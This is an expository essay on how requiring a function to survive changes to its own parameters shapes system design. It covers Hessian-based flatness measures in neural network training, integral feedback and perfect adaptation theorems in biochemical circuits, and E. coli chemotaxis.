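# Robustness to a system's own parameter changes in evolution and neural network training

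## What it means for a function to survive changes to its own parameters

Robustness to parameter changes is a system's ability to keep doing its job when its parameters change. Parameters are the quantities that determine how the system works, as opposed to the inputs it receives. In a living cell, they include genes and reaction rates. In an artificial neural network, they are the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies signals passing between units. A parameter perturbation is a change to these quantities while the task and the surroundings stay the same.

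Some theorems about biochemical circuits show that requiring a behaviour to survive parameter changes can determine part of a circuit's internal organisation. If a circuit's output must return exactly to its set point after a lasting disturbance, whatever the reaction rates, then under the theorems' conditions the circuit must contain integral feedback. This means it has a variable that accumulates the output's error and stops changing only when the error is zero.

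This raises two general questions. If a system must keep working when its own parts change, does that requirement determine how it is built? And do evolution and neural network training impose such a requirement? A yes to one question explains little without a yes to the other. A theorem about systems that survive every parameter change explains nothing about a trained network if training never required the network to survive parameter changes. And steady pressure towards robustness need not produce any particular structure if many different structures are robust.

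### Environment, state and parameters

People use the word "robust" for tolerance of several kinds of disturbance. One is a change in the environment, as when a bacterium's sugar supply runs low or a network trained on daylight photographs receives pictures taken at dusk. Another is state noise, a random disturbance of the system's moment-to-moment activity. A cell may by chance hold 40 copies of a protein now and 55 an hour later, or a random number may shift the activity of one unit during a single pass through a network. A third is a parameter perturbation, which lasts longer. A mutation slows an enzyme, and the enzyme stays slow in that cell and its descendants. An engineer rounds a weight from 0.3172 to 0.3 to save memory, and every later computation uses 0.3.

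A perturbation is classified by which quantity changes, whatever the cause. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness*, a simulation study of the genes that mark out the segments of a fly embryo, tests several changes separately: altering a single position in one simulated gene, much like a point mutation; multiplying all the parameters by random factors between 0.66 and 1.5; and scaling the starting amounts of two gene products by factors between 0.5 and 2. The paper suggests extreme stress, such as heat, acidity or starvation, as a realistic cause of the change to all parameters. A heatwave is an environmental event, but it can therefore act as a parameter perturbation in the cell.

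The line between state and parameter is blurry too. A protein's concentration is part of the state of the circuit that makes it, but is effectively constant for a fast reaction that the protein catalyses. *Towards an engineering theory of evolution* therefore suggests that a genetic circuit that tolerates noise in the concentration of a regulatory protein may also tolerate mutations that change how much of it the cell makes. Still, researchers can measure the two tolerances separately. In *Evolution of Robustness to Noise and Mutation in Gene Expression Dynamics*, Kaneko (2007) measured robustness to noise by the spread of a trait among genetically identical individuals, and robustness to mutation by the spread due to genetic differences. In both cases, a narrower spread means more robustness.

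### Broad optima and robust optima

In the theory of agents, a selection theorem is a result about what kind of internal structure a selection process, such as natural selection, machine learning or economic competition, will favour across a broad class of environments (Wentworth, 2021, *Selection Theorems*). The coherence theorems are an older example. They show that any betting strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

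Nayebi (2026) proved a recent theorem of this type in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. In the basic theorem, the agent bets, before acting, on whether a certain action will lead to a certain state at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more often. Regret is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best achievable. Nayebi showed that if regret is low on average over many such bets, an observer can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's bets alone, with an error that shrinks as *n* grows. When *n* = 1, the agent needs no accurate model. Earlier results of this type assumed competence on every goal, not just on average. The theorem varies only the task, so it doesn't cover changes to the agent's own parameters.

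Wentworth's follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (johnswentworth, 2021), distinguishes "broad" optima from "robust" ones. An optimum is a design that performs better than its neighbours. It is broad if small changes to its parameters reduce its performance only slightly, so that most small mutations are harmless. It is robust if small, lasting changes in the environment reduce its performance only slightly. These terms conflict somewhat with biological usage, since what biologists call mutational robustness is breadth in Wentworth's sense.

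Wentworth expected the important theorems to concern optima that are both broad and robust, and gave a reason for each property. Natural selection and gradient-based training reach a design through its neighbours, so neither has a route to a superb design surrounded by hopeless ones. Robustness is favoured because real selection works from a finite sample of environments, and the differences between samples penalise designs that fit only one. Wentworth also argued informally that broad optima should be modular. The reachability argument is probably weaker than it looks, at least as a reason to think that selection forces designs to have a particular structure, because a search needs only one passable route to a design, and a narrow ridge would serve as well as a wide plateau.

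A commenter doubted that robustness was a separate property, because evolution and gradient descent have no foresight. If an environment will change in a year in one of two ways, evolution will run identically in both cases until then, so it can favour designs that will survive the change only insofar as those designs are already broad. The commenter added that a fixed design in a slightly altered environment is much like a slightly altered design in a fixed environment. Wentworth agreed for a process that optimises one unchanging function, but replied that evolution and training optimise over many random samples, and that this creates the selection for robustness.

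Some algebra supports the idea that a network that tolerates changes to its weights also tolerates changes to its input. The first layer of a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. If the input shifts by δ, the result shifts by *W*δ. Changing the weights by Δ*W* = *W*δ*x*ᵀ/‖*x*‖² instead would produce the same shift, and the size of this change is at most ‖*W*‖‖δ‖/‖*x*‖. So a network that barely reacts to small changes in its first-layer weights cannot react strongly to small changes in its input, up to a factor of ‖*W*‖/‖*x*‖. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this multiplicative structure to bound a network's sensitivity to inputs by its sensitivity to weights.

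According to *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023), however, that factor varies so much that the two sensitivities can correlate positively in one experimental setting and negatively in another. The equivalence also holds for only one input at a time. The matching Δ*W* depends on *x*, so a shift common to all inputs need not correspond to any single change of weights. Some weight changes also match no change of input, since changing a weight in the last layer can give outputs that no input would have given.

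Experiments on neural networks give mixed evidence on whether robustness to weight changes goes with robustness to input changes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (2024) reports a test on a network with a hidden layer of 2,000 units, in which noise on the weights and noise on the inputs produced similar distributions of outputs. But the weights were random and untrained, and the noise on each number was proportional to that number's size, which makes the two disturbances nearly the same by construction. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that a network whose ordinary loss changes little when its weights change may still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors.

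Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, directly compared sensitivity to environments and to mutations in 4,656 yeast strains, each lacking one gene. For each strain, Lehner counted the growth conditions it handled badly and the further mutations that were lethal or damaging in combination with the missing gene. The rank correlation between the two counts was 0.39. Two independent data sets on growth conditions also had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other, so measurement error must hide much of the overlap between the two kinds of sensitivity. Lehner concluded that tolerance of mutations may often arise as a by-product of selection for tolerance of environments.

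The commenter is therefore partly right. The two tolerances overlap in yeast and, under some conditions, in networks, so a system may acquire breadth without selection for it. But the overlap is too loose for evidence about one tolerance to substitute for evidence about the other.

### Measuring sensitivity to parameters

"Not too sensitive to parameters" needs an exact definition, which is easiest to give for neural networks. A network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer adds up the signals from the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The weights form a list of numbers, θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does its task with those weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss,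 and repeats. Each step changes θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient (the list of slopes) and η is a small step size.

At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so how the loss changes nearby depends on curvature. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope along weight *i* changes as weight *j* changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The trace, tr H, is the sum of these curvatures, and the determinant, det H, is their product.

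Now add a small change ε to the weights. To second order,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

At a minimum g = 0 and the middle term drops out. Let the entries of ε be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². The average of ε_i ε_j is then s² when *i* = *j* and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging:

average of L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + (s²/2) tr H.

The trace thus measures average sensitivity. In the worst case, a change of length at most ρ does damage of (ρ²/2)λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. This happens when the change is along the direction of sharpest curvature. An appendix to *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) derives the corresponding upper bound from the same expansion.

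The remaining measure is the size of the region in which the loss stays low. Parameter changes ε that raise the loss by no more than a small amount *c* satisfy ½ εᵀHε ≤ *c*. They fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along each eigenvector of H is √(2*c*/λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of these widths, and therefore to 1/√(det H). *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form. Wentworth meant this measure by the width of a peak.

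For a network with two weights and H = [[1, 0], [0, 4]], the trace of H is 5, the largest eigenvalue is 4 and the determinant is 4, so 1/√(det H) = 0.5. Noise with s = 0.1 on each weight raises the loss by 0.01/2 × 5 = 0.025 on average. The average squared length of this noise is 0.02. A change with that squared length raises the loss by 0.04 if it points along the second weight and by 0.01 if it points along the first. If the loss may rise by at most 0.02, the permitted region is an ellipse that extends 0.2 from the minimum along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, with an area of about 0.063.

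Other Hessians show how the measures can disagree about which minimum is flatter:

| Hessian | Average: tr H | Worst direction: λ_max | Size of region: 1/√(det H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 4]] | 5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| [[0.5, 0], [0, 4.5]] | 5 | 4.5 | 0.67 |

The bottom row has the largest low-loss region but also the largest worst-case rise in loss. The choice between these measures can affect which minimum training reaches. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that penalising the average rise in loss favours minima with a small trace, while penalising the worst-direction rise favours minima with a small largest eigenvalue. In a four-parameter example from the paper, two variants of one training method settled at different minima for this reason.

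None of the measures depends only on the function that a network computes. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², where only the product of the two weights matters. At the minimum x₁ = x₂ = 1, the trace of the Hessian is 4. At x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0.1, the product is the same but the trace is about 200. Tahmasebi and colleagues note that the determinant does not change under this rescaling. But the determinant is zero at every minimum in this example, because the weights can move along the curve x₁x₂ = 1 without changing the loss, so it is not much help here either.

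Zero eigenvalues are common in real networks, and they make the volume formula give infinity. Sareen and colleagues leave out the free directions that come from symmetries and multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found the same problem in a network that reads handwritten digits, where some pixels never appear in the test images and the weights attached to them can take any value. They weight the region by the probability distribution from which training draws its starting weights, which keeps the total finite. They also follow the region outward until the network's behaviour actually changes, instead of estimating its extent from the curvature at the centre. This is an advantage because H describes only small changes, and losing a whole gene or coarsely rounding every weight is not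 a small change.

### Questions for each case

Claims that a system "evolved to be robust" or that training "finds flat minima" leave out most of what it means for a function to survive changes to its own parameters. The answers to five questions supply the missing details.

- What moves, and what is exempt? A circuit may tolerate any change in its reaction rates and still fail if one reaction disappears.
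- Must the function survive exactly, or only approximately? Integral feedback follows from a demand for exact return to the set point. A small permitted error may let in many other designs.
- Must it survive for all values of the parameters, or on average over some distribution? The trace and the largest eigenvalue already give different answers for small changes.
- How strong is the pressure? Breadth that saves one offspring in a million matters less than noise at every training step.
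- What structure appears, and do all systems that meet the demand share it, or only the ones that somebody happened to examine?

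## Perfect adaptation in biochemical circuits and the structure it forces

Calcium in a mammal's blood plasma stays within tight limits even during lactation, which continually drains calcium from the body. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, cite this as a case of robust perfect adaptation, in which a system's output returns exactly to its set point after a lasting change in input, though it may rise or fall for a while first. The system does this without any tuning of parameters, and must keep this ability when its parameters change.

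### Feedback, subtraction and division

Let y be the output and d a constant disturbance that pushes it up. Integral feedback adds a variable z:

dy/dt = d − a·y − b·z

dz/dt = y − y₀

The output y decays at rate a, z pushes it down with strength b, and y₀ is the set point. The variable z rises while y is above y₀ and falls while y is below it, so z records the accumulated error. At steady state, dz/dt is zero, so y = y₀ whatever the values of a, b and d, and z = (d − a·y₀)/b. The system approaches the steady state for all positive a and b. With a = b = y₀ = 1, doubling d from 1 to 2 moves z from 0 to 1 and leaves y at 1. If z is the concentration of a molecule, it can't be negative, so the circuit adapts only while d is at least a·y₀.

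A circuit could instead measure the input and subtract its effect. Suppose that an input I raises the output at rate p·I and also holds an intermediate molecule at the level c·I, and that each unit of this molecule lowers the output at rate q. With constant production s and decay rate g, the steady output is

y = (s + (p − q·c)·I)/g.

If p = q·c, y does not depend on the input I. With all five constants equal to 1, y is 1 at every input. But if c rises by 5%, y becomes 1 − 0.05·I, which is 0.95 when I = 1 and 0.5 when I = 10. The settings with p = q·c form a surface in parameter space, and almost any change to the parameters moves the system off it.

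Subtraction is to blame for this, and feedforward as such is not. ("Feedforward" means that the circuit responds to its input directly, without monitoring its output.) In a circuit that divides, the input makes the output at rate γI and an intermediate molecule x at rate αI, and x speeds up the removal of the output:

dx/dt = αI − βx

dy/dt = γI − δxy

The steady level of x is αI/β, so the steady output y is γI/(δx) = βγ/(αδ). The input I cancels for any positive constants. With all the constants equal to 1, raising α by 5% lowers the steady output from 1 to 0.952 at every input, so the set point moves but the output still adapts exactly to changes in the input.

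This circuit has no feedback from the output to anything upstream, yet it contains an integrator. Define w = γx − αy. The terms in I cancel when we combine the two equations, leaving

dw/dt = αδ·x·(y − y*), where y* = βγ/(αδ).

So w accumulates the output's error, weighted by x, and stops changing only when the error is zero. No molecule in the circuit has the concentration w, so a biologist could not find the integrator by searching the list of parts.

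### A search through three-node circuits

In *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009) tested all 16,038 ways of wiring three enzymes that let a signal get from the input enzyme to the output enzyme. A wiring, or topology, specifies which enzymes each enzyme activates, inhibits or does not affect. They simulated each topology with 10,000 random sets of rate constants, raising the input by 20% each time. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20% and then settled within 2% of its starting level. About one simulated circuit in 10,000 passed.

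In 395 wirings, more than 10 of the 10,000 parameter sets passed. All 395 contained at least one of two arrangements. One is a negative feedback loop that runs through a "buffer" enzyme, which integrates the error. The other is an incoherent feedforward loop, in which two paths from input to output have opposite effects. The activity of a "proportioner" enzyme on one of these paths stays proportional to that of the input enzyme.

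The bar for calling a wiring robust was low, since 10 sets in 10,000 is 0.1%. The highest count among the examples in the paper's design table is 133. Nor was the adaptation exact, and the enzyme model shows why. Let B be the active fraction of the buffer enzyme. The output C activates it, and another enzyme, present in a constant amount, deactivates it:

dB/dt = k·C·(1 − B)/(1 − B + K) − k′·B/(B + K)

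K is the Michaelis constant, the amount of target at which an enzyme works at half its top speed. If K is tiny, both enzymes work near top speed, both fractions are close to 1, and dB/dt is approximately k·C − k′. B is then an integrator with set point k′/k. A disturbance that drives B from 0.3 to 0.7 shifts the steady output by about 4% when K = 0.01 and by 36% when K = 0.1. Within this family of models, the feedback circuit approaches perfect adaptation as K goes to zero but doesn't reach it at any actual setting.

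In *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, a commentary on the search, Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009) note that the search explored less than 4% of the parameter space. They add that it assumed the total amount of each enzyme is fixed, which holds only over times much shorter than cells take to make and destroy proteins. They also describe earlier simulations in which François and Siggia selected random gene networks using fitness functions that rewarded adaptation, and ended up with two classes of network, both using integral feedback. This suggests that selection for a behaviour can produce integral control without separately rewarding tolerance of parameter changes.

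### From three nodes to any number

Ma and colleagues also explained algebraically why only two arrangements turned up. Call the input node A, the regulator B and the output C, and let f_B and f_C be the rates at which B and C change. After a small change of input, the steady output is the same as before if

(∂f_B/∂A)·(∂f_C/∂B) − (∂f_B/∂B)·(∂f_C/∂A) = 0.

Either both products are zero or they are equal and nonzero. If A acts directly on C, both can be zero only when ∂f_B/∂B = 0, meaning B's rate of change doesn't depend on B itself. Such a node is an integrator because it adds up its input over time. If the products are nonzero, the two paths from A to C must cancel. In the dividing circuit above, the products are −αδy and −βγ, which are equal exactly when y is at its set point.

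Two products can always be made equal by choosing the right parameter values, as in the subtracting circuit, but robustness requires them to stay equal throughout an open set of values, meaning a region in which every point has some room around it in every direction. A polynomial that is zero throughout such a region is zero everywhere, so the cancellation must come from the form of the equations rather than from particular values.

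Araujo and Liotta extended the argument to networks of any size. With n nodes, the condition becomes a determinant with up to (n − 1)! terms, or up to 24 for five nodes. Each term is the product of the strengths of the links along one route from input to output, the strengths of the links in any feedback loops that lie off the route, and each remaining node's effect on its own rate of change. They proved that these terms can sum to zero robustly only in two types of group, each corresponding to a kind of module.

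An opposer module contains a node whose rate of change doesn't depend on its own level. This node must sit in a feedback loop, where it integrates the error in whatever regulates it. A balancer module has parallel paths that split at one node and meet again at another. The nodes along the paths respond linearly to the node where the paths split, and the node where they meet combines them so that the effect of the input cancels. Every adapting network is made up of these two kinds of module. If the same node is both input and output, there are no parallel paths to balance, so the network can adapt only through opposer modules.

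Large networks can adapt in ways that no search of three-node networks could find. Several integrators can act together in a group of interlinked loops, which Araujo and Liotta call an opposing set, and an opposer module can feed into a balancer module. Each of these arrangements needs at least five nodes if input and output are distinct. The same wiring can also support different mechanisms. One twelve-node network in the paper adapts in two different ways, depending on which of two nodes has the kinetics of an integrator. The theorem therefore narrows the possible designs to a large family with a common principle.

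Researchers disagree about whether other methods can find the whole family. In *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*, Bhattacharya, Raman and Tangirala (2022) linearized the rate equations around a steady state. They required the linear system to be stable, its output to respond to a step change in the input, and that response to decay to zero. They concluded that a network of any size needs negative feedback or an incoherent feedforward loop to adapt, and claimed that their necessary conditions were the strictest so far.

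Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures*, replied that these designs were enlarged versions of the three-node ones. They argued that the method used by Bhattacharya and colleagues had missed opposing sets and networks that combine several modules. They also objected, correctly, that Bhattacharya and colleagues had swapped the names of the two modules.

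Araujo and Liotta have the stronger argument on coverage. According to their reply, Bhattacharya and colleagues considered only the cases in which all the terms are individually zero or the terms cancel one another. A long sum can also be zero when some terms are zero and the rest cancel. I see nothing in this omission that counts against control theory in general, because both approaches express a zero final response as the same condition on the same determinant. The two sides also do not dispute the need for integral control.

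### The internal model principle

Control engineers had a general form of this result by the 1970s, when Francis and Wonham worked out what a controller must contain to keep an output at its target robustly despite disturbances. As Araujo and Liotta (2023) summarise it in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, any such system splits into two parts after a suitable change of coordinates. One part receives only the output and can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance, and the other contains everything else. The result is called the "internal model principle" because the first part reproduces the disturbance's behaviour over time.

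For a constant disturbance, the internal model is an integrator. To cancel the disturbance, a controller must keep applying a constant correction after the error reaches zero. A component that responds only to the present error would stop correcting at that point. An integrator holds its output constant when the error is zero, and it can do so at any level, so it can cancel any constant disturbance.

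The model a circuit needs depends on the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, "model" is a strong word for what is just a quantity that can stay constant. Suppose instead that d in the feedback circuit above grows steadily at rate r. For the output to settle, b·z must grow at the same rate, so dz/dt = r/b and y = y₀ + r/b. The single integrator leaves a permanent error, and removing it takes another integrator. The structure that a theorem forces thus depends on the class of disturbances as well as on the demand for robustness.

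In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe it as well known that, for a large class of nonlinear systems, robust perfect adaptation occurs if and only if there is integral feedback. Khammash (2021) argues in *Perfect adaptation in biology* that constraints like this one let biologists look past the details of how a cell implements its regulation.

The inference has limits, because adaptation can also arise without fine-tuning. *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2026) proves that at least one substance adapts, unless the parameters are finely tuned, in any connected reaction system that exchanges at least one substance with its surroundings and satisfies detailed balance. Detailed balance means that every reaction runs equally fast in both directions at equilibrium. Finding an adapting molecule in a cell is therefore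 weak evidence that selection favoured its adaptation.

### The antithetic circuit and its set point

Araujo and Liotta's 2023 theorem covers the chemistry that diagrams of nodes and arrows leave out. It applies to reactions that obey the law of mass action, which means that a reaction's rate is proportional to the product of its reactants' concentrations. They proved that every adapting network of this kind contains at least one integral, and that each integral comes from adding and subtracting multiples of the rate equations. In a model of the circuit with which *E. coli* responds to osmotic pressure, one such combination fixes the ratio between two forms of the sensor protein EnvZ. A second combination, given that ratio, fixes the concentration of the phosphorylated form of the protein OmpR.

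Their simplest example is the antithetic circuit, which bacteria use and which biologists have also built artificially. The regulated molecule R drives production of a protein X₁. The cell makes another protein, X₂, at a constant rate. When X₁ and X₂ meet, they bind irreversibly and put each other out of action:

dX₁/dt = k₁R − k₂X₁X₂

dX₂/dt = k₃ − k₂X₁X₂

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the binding term:

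d(X₁ − X₂)/dt = k₁R − k₃

The difference X₁ − X₂ is an integrator, and it can be constant only when R = k₃/k₁. Araujo and Liotta print the inverse of this ratio. Briat and Khammash (2022), in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, give it correctly as μ/θ in their own notation.

Doubling the binding constant k₂, or any constant in the process that the circuit regulates, does not change the set point. But the circuit does not protect the set point against changes in k₁ or k₃. A 10% rise in k₃ raises it by 10%, and a 10% rise in k₁ lowers it by 9%.

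No design could avoid this entirely, because the set point is a concentration and something in the circuit has to supply a concentration. Every rate constant has time in its units, so it takes at least two of them to define a concentration, unless the circuit has a conserved total to use instead. *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks* (Gupta and Khammash, 2022) studies circuits whose set point depends on as few constants as possible. According to Briat and Khammash, it proves that when two reaction rates define the set point, perfect adaptation implies an integrator. If there are so few molecules that reactions happen at random moments, the integrator must include an antithetic pair. This state noise makes the required structure more specific, since without it a single molecular species can serve as the integrator.

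The proofs also assume stability. If X₂ directly drives production of R, and R decays at a constant rate, the circuit settles for all positive constants. Briat and Khammash simulated a version with one more step between the controller and the output. Without noise, this version oscillates indefinitely, but the average output over many noisy cells still converges to the set point.

### Changing the rate laws as well as the constants

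Mass action is an idealisation that works well in a test tube, but cells are crowded and divided into compartments, and their molecules don't mix freely. Hirono, Gupta and Khammash (2023), in *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, therefore asked which adaptation persists under any choice of rate law. Their theorem fixes the list of reactions and lets each rate be almost any function of the reacting molecules' concentrations, provided the system remains stable.

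The antithetic circuit with its loop closed has five reactions: X₂ drives production of R, R decays, R drives production of X₁, X₂ is produced at a constant rate, and X₁ and X₂ bind. We select the species X₁ and X₂ and three of the reactions, which are the production of R, the decay of R and the binding. This selection includes every reaction in which X₁ or X₂ is a reactant, as the theorem requires. The answer is the number of selected reactions (3), minus the number of selected species (2), minus the number of independent cycles (1, because making and removing R at equal rates leaves all amounts unchanged), plus the number of conserved quantities that involve the selected species (0), which gives 0.

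The total is zero, which makes the selection a "buffering structure". Changes to the parameters inside it don't affect the steady concentrations outside it. R is outside, so its steady level doesn't depend on the constants or rate laws of the three selected reactions. The two reactions left out make X₁ and X₂, with constants k₁ and k₃. Hirono and colleagues proved that every case of adaptation that holds under all rate laws corresponds to a structure of this kind, and showed how to construct its integrators.

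They also report that many of the designs allowed under mass action "drop out" when the rate laws may vary. In the dividing circuit, for example, suppose that x removes the output at a rate proportional to x^1.05 instead of x. The steady output is then proportional to I^(−0.05), so doubling the input lowers it by 3.4%. The circuit adapts perfectly whatever its constants, but only if the rate law has exactly the right exponent. The antithetic circuit requires only that the binding remove one X₁ for each X₂, which is a fact about the reaction itself.

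Hirono and colleagues hypothesize that if adaptation is crucial for survival, evolution might select designs that work under any rate law. This would require rate laws to vary enough, between cells or over generations, for this robustness to affect fitness.

### Leaks, dilution and protein complexes

Every integrator so far holds its level perfectly when the error is zero. Molecules decay, however, so suppose that z in the feedback circuit leaks away at a small rate e:

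dz/dt = y − y₀ − e·z

At the steady state z = (y − y₀)/e. Substituting this into the equation for y gives

y = (y₀ + e·d/b)/(1 + a·e/b).

With a = b = y₀ = 1 and e = 0.01, the leak makes adaptation only slightly imperfect. Doubling d from 1 to 2 moves y from 1.000 to 1.010, whereas without feedback y would go from 1 to 2.

Growth causes such a leak in any dividing cell, because it dilutes everything the cell contains. If the cell doubles every 30 minutes, dilution removes about 2.3% of each protein per minute. In the antithetic circuit, diluting both proteins at rate e changes the equation for their difference to

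d(X₁ − X₂)/dt = k₁R − k₃ − e·(X₁ − X₂),

and R settles at (k₃ + e·(X₁ − X₂))/k₁. With k₁ = k₃ = 1 and e = 0.02, a load that requires 5 more units of X₂ than of X₁ holds R at 0.90. A load that requires 10 more holds it at 0.80. A slow leak can thus cause a large error if the controller proteins are abundant.

Single-protein integrators have a related weakness. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains that they generally need the protein to break down at a rate that doesn't depend on its concentration. This happens when the enzyme that breaks it down is saturated. Any additional breakdown in proportion to the protein's concentration makes the integrator leaky.

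The saturated-enzyme circuits in the three-node search ignore the time that an enzyme spends bound to its target. Jeynes-Smith and Araujo (2023), in *Protein–protein complexes can undermine ultrasensitivity-dependent biological adaptation*, modelled all the bound forms in a two-protein version and tried 300,000 sets of parameters. The free, active form of the output protein adapted in none of them. The total of the free form and the form bound to its target could adapt, but while this total held steady, the free form was practically absent. Adaptation of the total may be of no use to the cell if its next step depends on free protein.

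About 5.5% of the parameter sets gave adaptation of the total, compared with 6.4% for the free protein in the simplified model. Only 3.8% gave adaptation in both models. The simplified model also overestimated the range of inputs over which adaptation holds. The overestimate was largest when the target proteins far outnumbered the enzymes, the condition that is supposed to justify the simplification.

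### What the proofs hold fixed

The following table shows whether each circuit still adapts exactly to its input after three kinds of change.

| Circuit | Constants change | Rate laws change | Growth dilutes every molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting feedforward | No | No | No |
| Dividing feedforward | Yes | No | No |
| Antithetic feedback | Yes | Yes | No |

As the set of permitted changes grows, fewer designs still adapt perfectly, and eventually none of these three does. Dilution causes only a small error in the dividing circuit. With all constants at 1 and a dilution rate of 0.01, doubling the input from 1 to 2 changes the output from 1.000 to 1.005.

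The proof depends more on the word "exactly" than on any other premise. In the leak formula, e and b appear only as the ratio e/b, so e = 1 and b = 100 give the same outputs as e = 0.01 and b = 1, and doubling d again moves y from 1.000 to 1.010. But with e = 1, z loses its record of past errors within about one unit of time, as fast as the output decays. The circuit is then no longer an integrator in any useful sense, and instead applies strong feedback from the present error. If an error of 1% is acceptable, the theorem no longer applies, and a circuit with hardly any memory is enough.

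*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell.

The proofs require exact adaptation only throughout a small open set of parameter values, because an equality that holds exactly throughout such a set can't be the result of tuning. If some error is allowed, however, even the subtracting circuit meets the requirement in a small enough region around p = q·c, so the size of the parameter changes matters.

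Finally, all the proofs keep the wiring fixed while the constants vary. Multiplying rate constants cannot add a missing reaction, because its constant is zero and stays zero. A leak is a reaction whose constant has changed from zero to a nonzero value. Araujo and Liotta give an example of rewiring in the antithetic circuit. If evolution puts production of X₂ partly under the control of another protein, X₃, at rate k₄X₃, the set point becomes (k₃ + k₄X₃)/k₁, and R varies with X₃. One remedy is a further protein that regulates X₃ through its own integrator.

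The adaptation theorems apply to mutations that change a circuit's constants, such as one that slows an enzyme. They don't guarantee adaptation after a mutation that changes the wiring, such as one that deletes a gene or creates a new regulatory link. Briat and Khammash describe how this affects artificial circuits, which use up their host cell's energy and materials. A cell with a mutation that breaks the circuit can grow faster than its neighbours, and its descendants take over the population. Briat and Khammash suggest tying the circuit to something the cell needs to survive, so that any cell whose circuit fails will die.

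## Bacterial chemotaxis and the perturbations a cell meets

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming towards attractants such as the amino acid aspartate and away from repellents. Researchers have changed the parameters of its steering circuit in living cells and measured whether the circuit still adapts.

The cell swims in runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. The Biocircuits textbook chapter *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, so it compares them over time. If the attractant level is rising, the cell tumbles less often and keeps swimming in the same direction for longer.

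This works only if the tumbling rate returns to its baseline whenever the attractant level stops changing. Without this adaptation, a cell in a rich region would hardly tumble, so a further rise in attractant could not lower the rate and the cell could no longer steer. Adaptation lets *E. coli* follow gradients across five orders of magnitude of background concentration.

### The methylation circuit

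The circuit's receptors span the cell membrane. Each forms a complex with CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. The complex switches between active and inactive states.

1. In an active complex, CheA attaches phosphate to itself and passes it to a small protein, CheY.
2. CheY carrying phosphate (CheY-P) diffuses to the motors and makes the cell tumble. Another protein, CheZ, strips the phosphate off again.
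3. Attractant binds to the receptors and makes them less likely to be active. CheY-P falls, and the cell tumbles less.
4. The enzyme CheR keeps adding methyl groups to the receptors, which make them more likely to be active. The enzyme CheB removes methyl groups from active receptors. With fewer receptors active, CheB removes fewer groups, so methylation rises.
5. Over some minutes, the extra methylation restores the receptors' activity until removal balances addition again.

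CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB work faster. Biologists often thought this second feedback loop caused exact adaptation.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a different cause. Let A be the amount of active receptor and M the amount of methylated receptor. In the simplest version of their model,

dM/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A).

V_R is the speed of CheR, which works flat out because receptors far outnumber it. V_B is the top speed of CheB, and K is the amount of active receptor at which CheB works at half that speed. At steady state

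A* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R),

and the attractant level doesn't appear. Substituting A* back into the first equation gives

dM/dt = V_B·K·(A* − A)/((K + A*)(K + A)).

So methylation integrates the error in receptor activity, multiplied by a positive factor. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that integral feedback is inherent in the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral feedback. The necessity theorems later made this claim precise.

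The set point A* depends on the enzymes. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 2, A* is 1, and a 10% rise in V_R moves it to 1.22. If V_R reaches V_B, there is no steady state, and methylation rises until all the receptors' sites are methylated.

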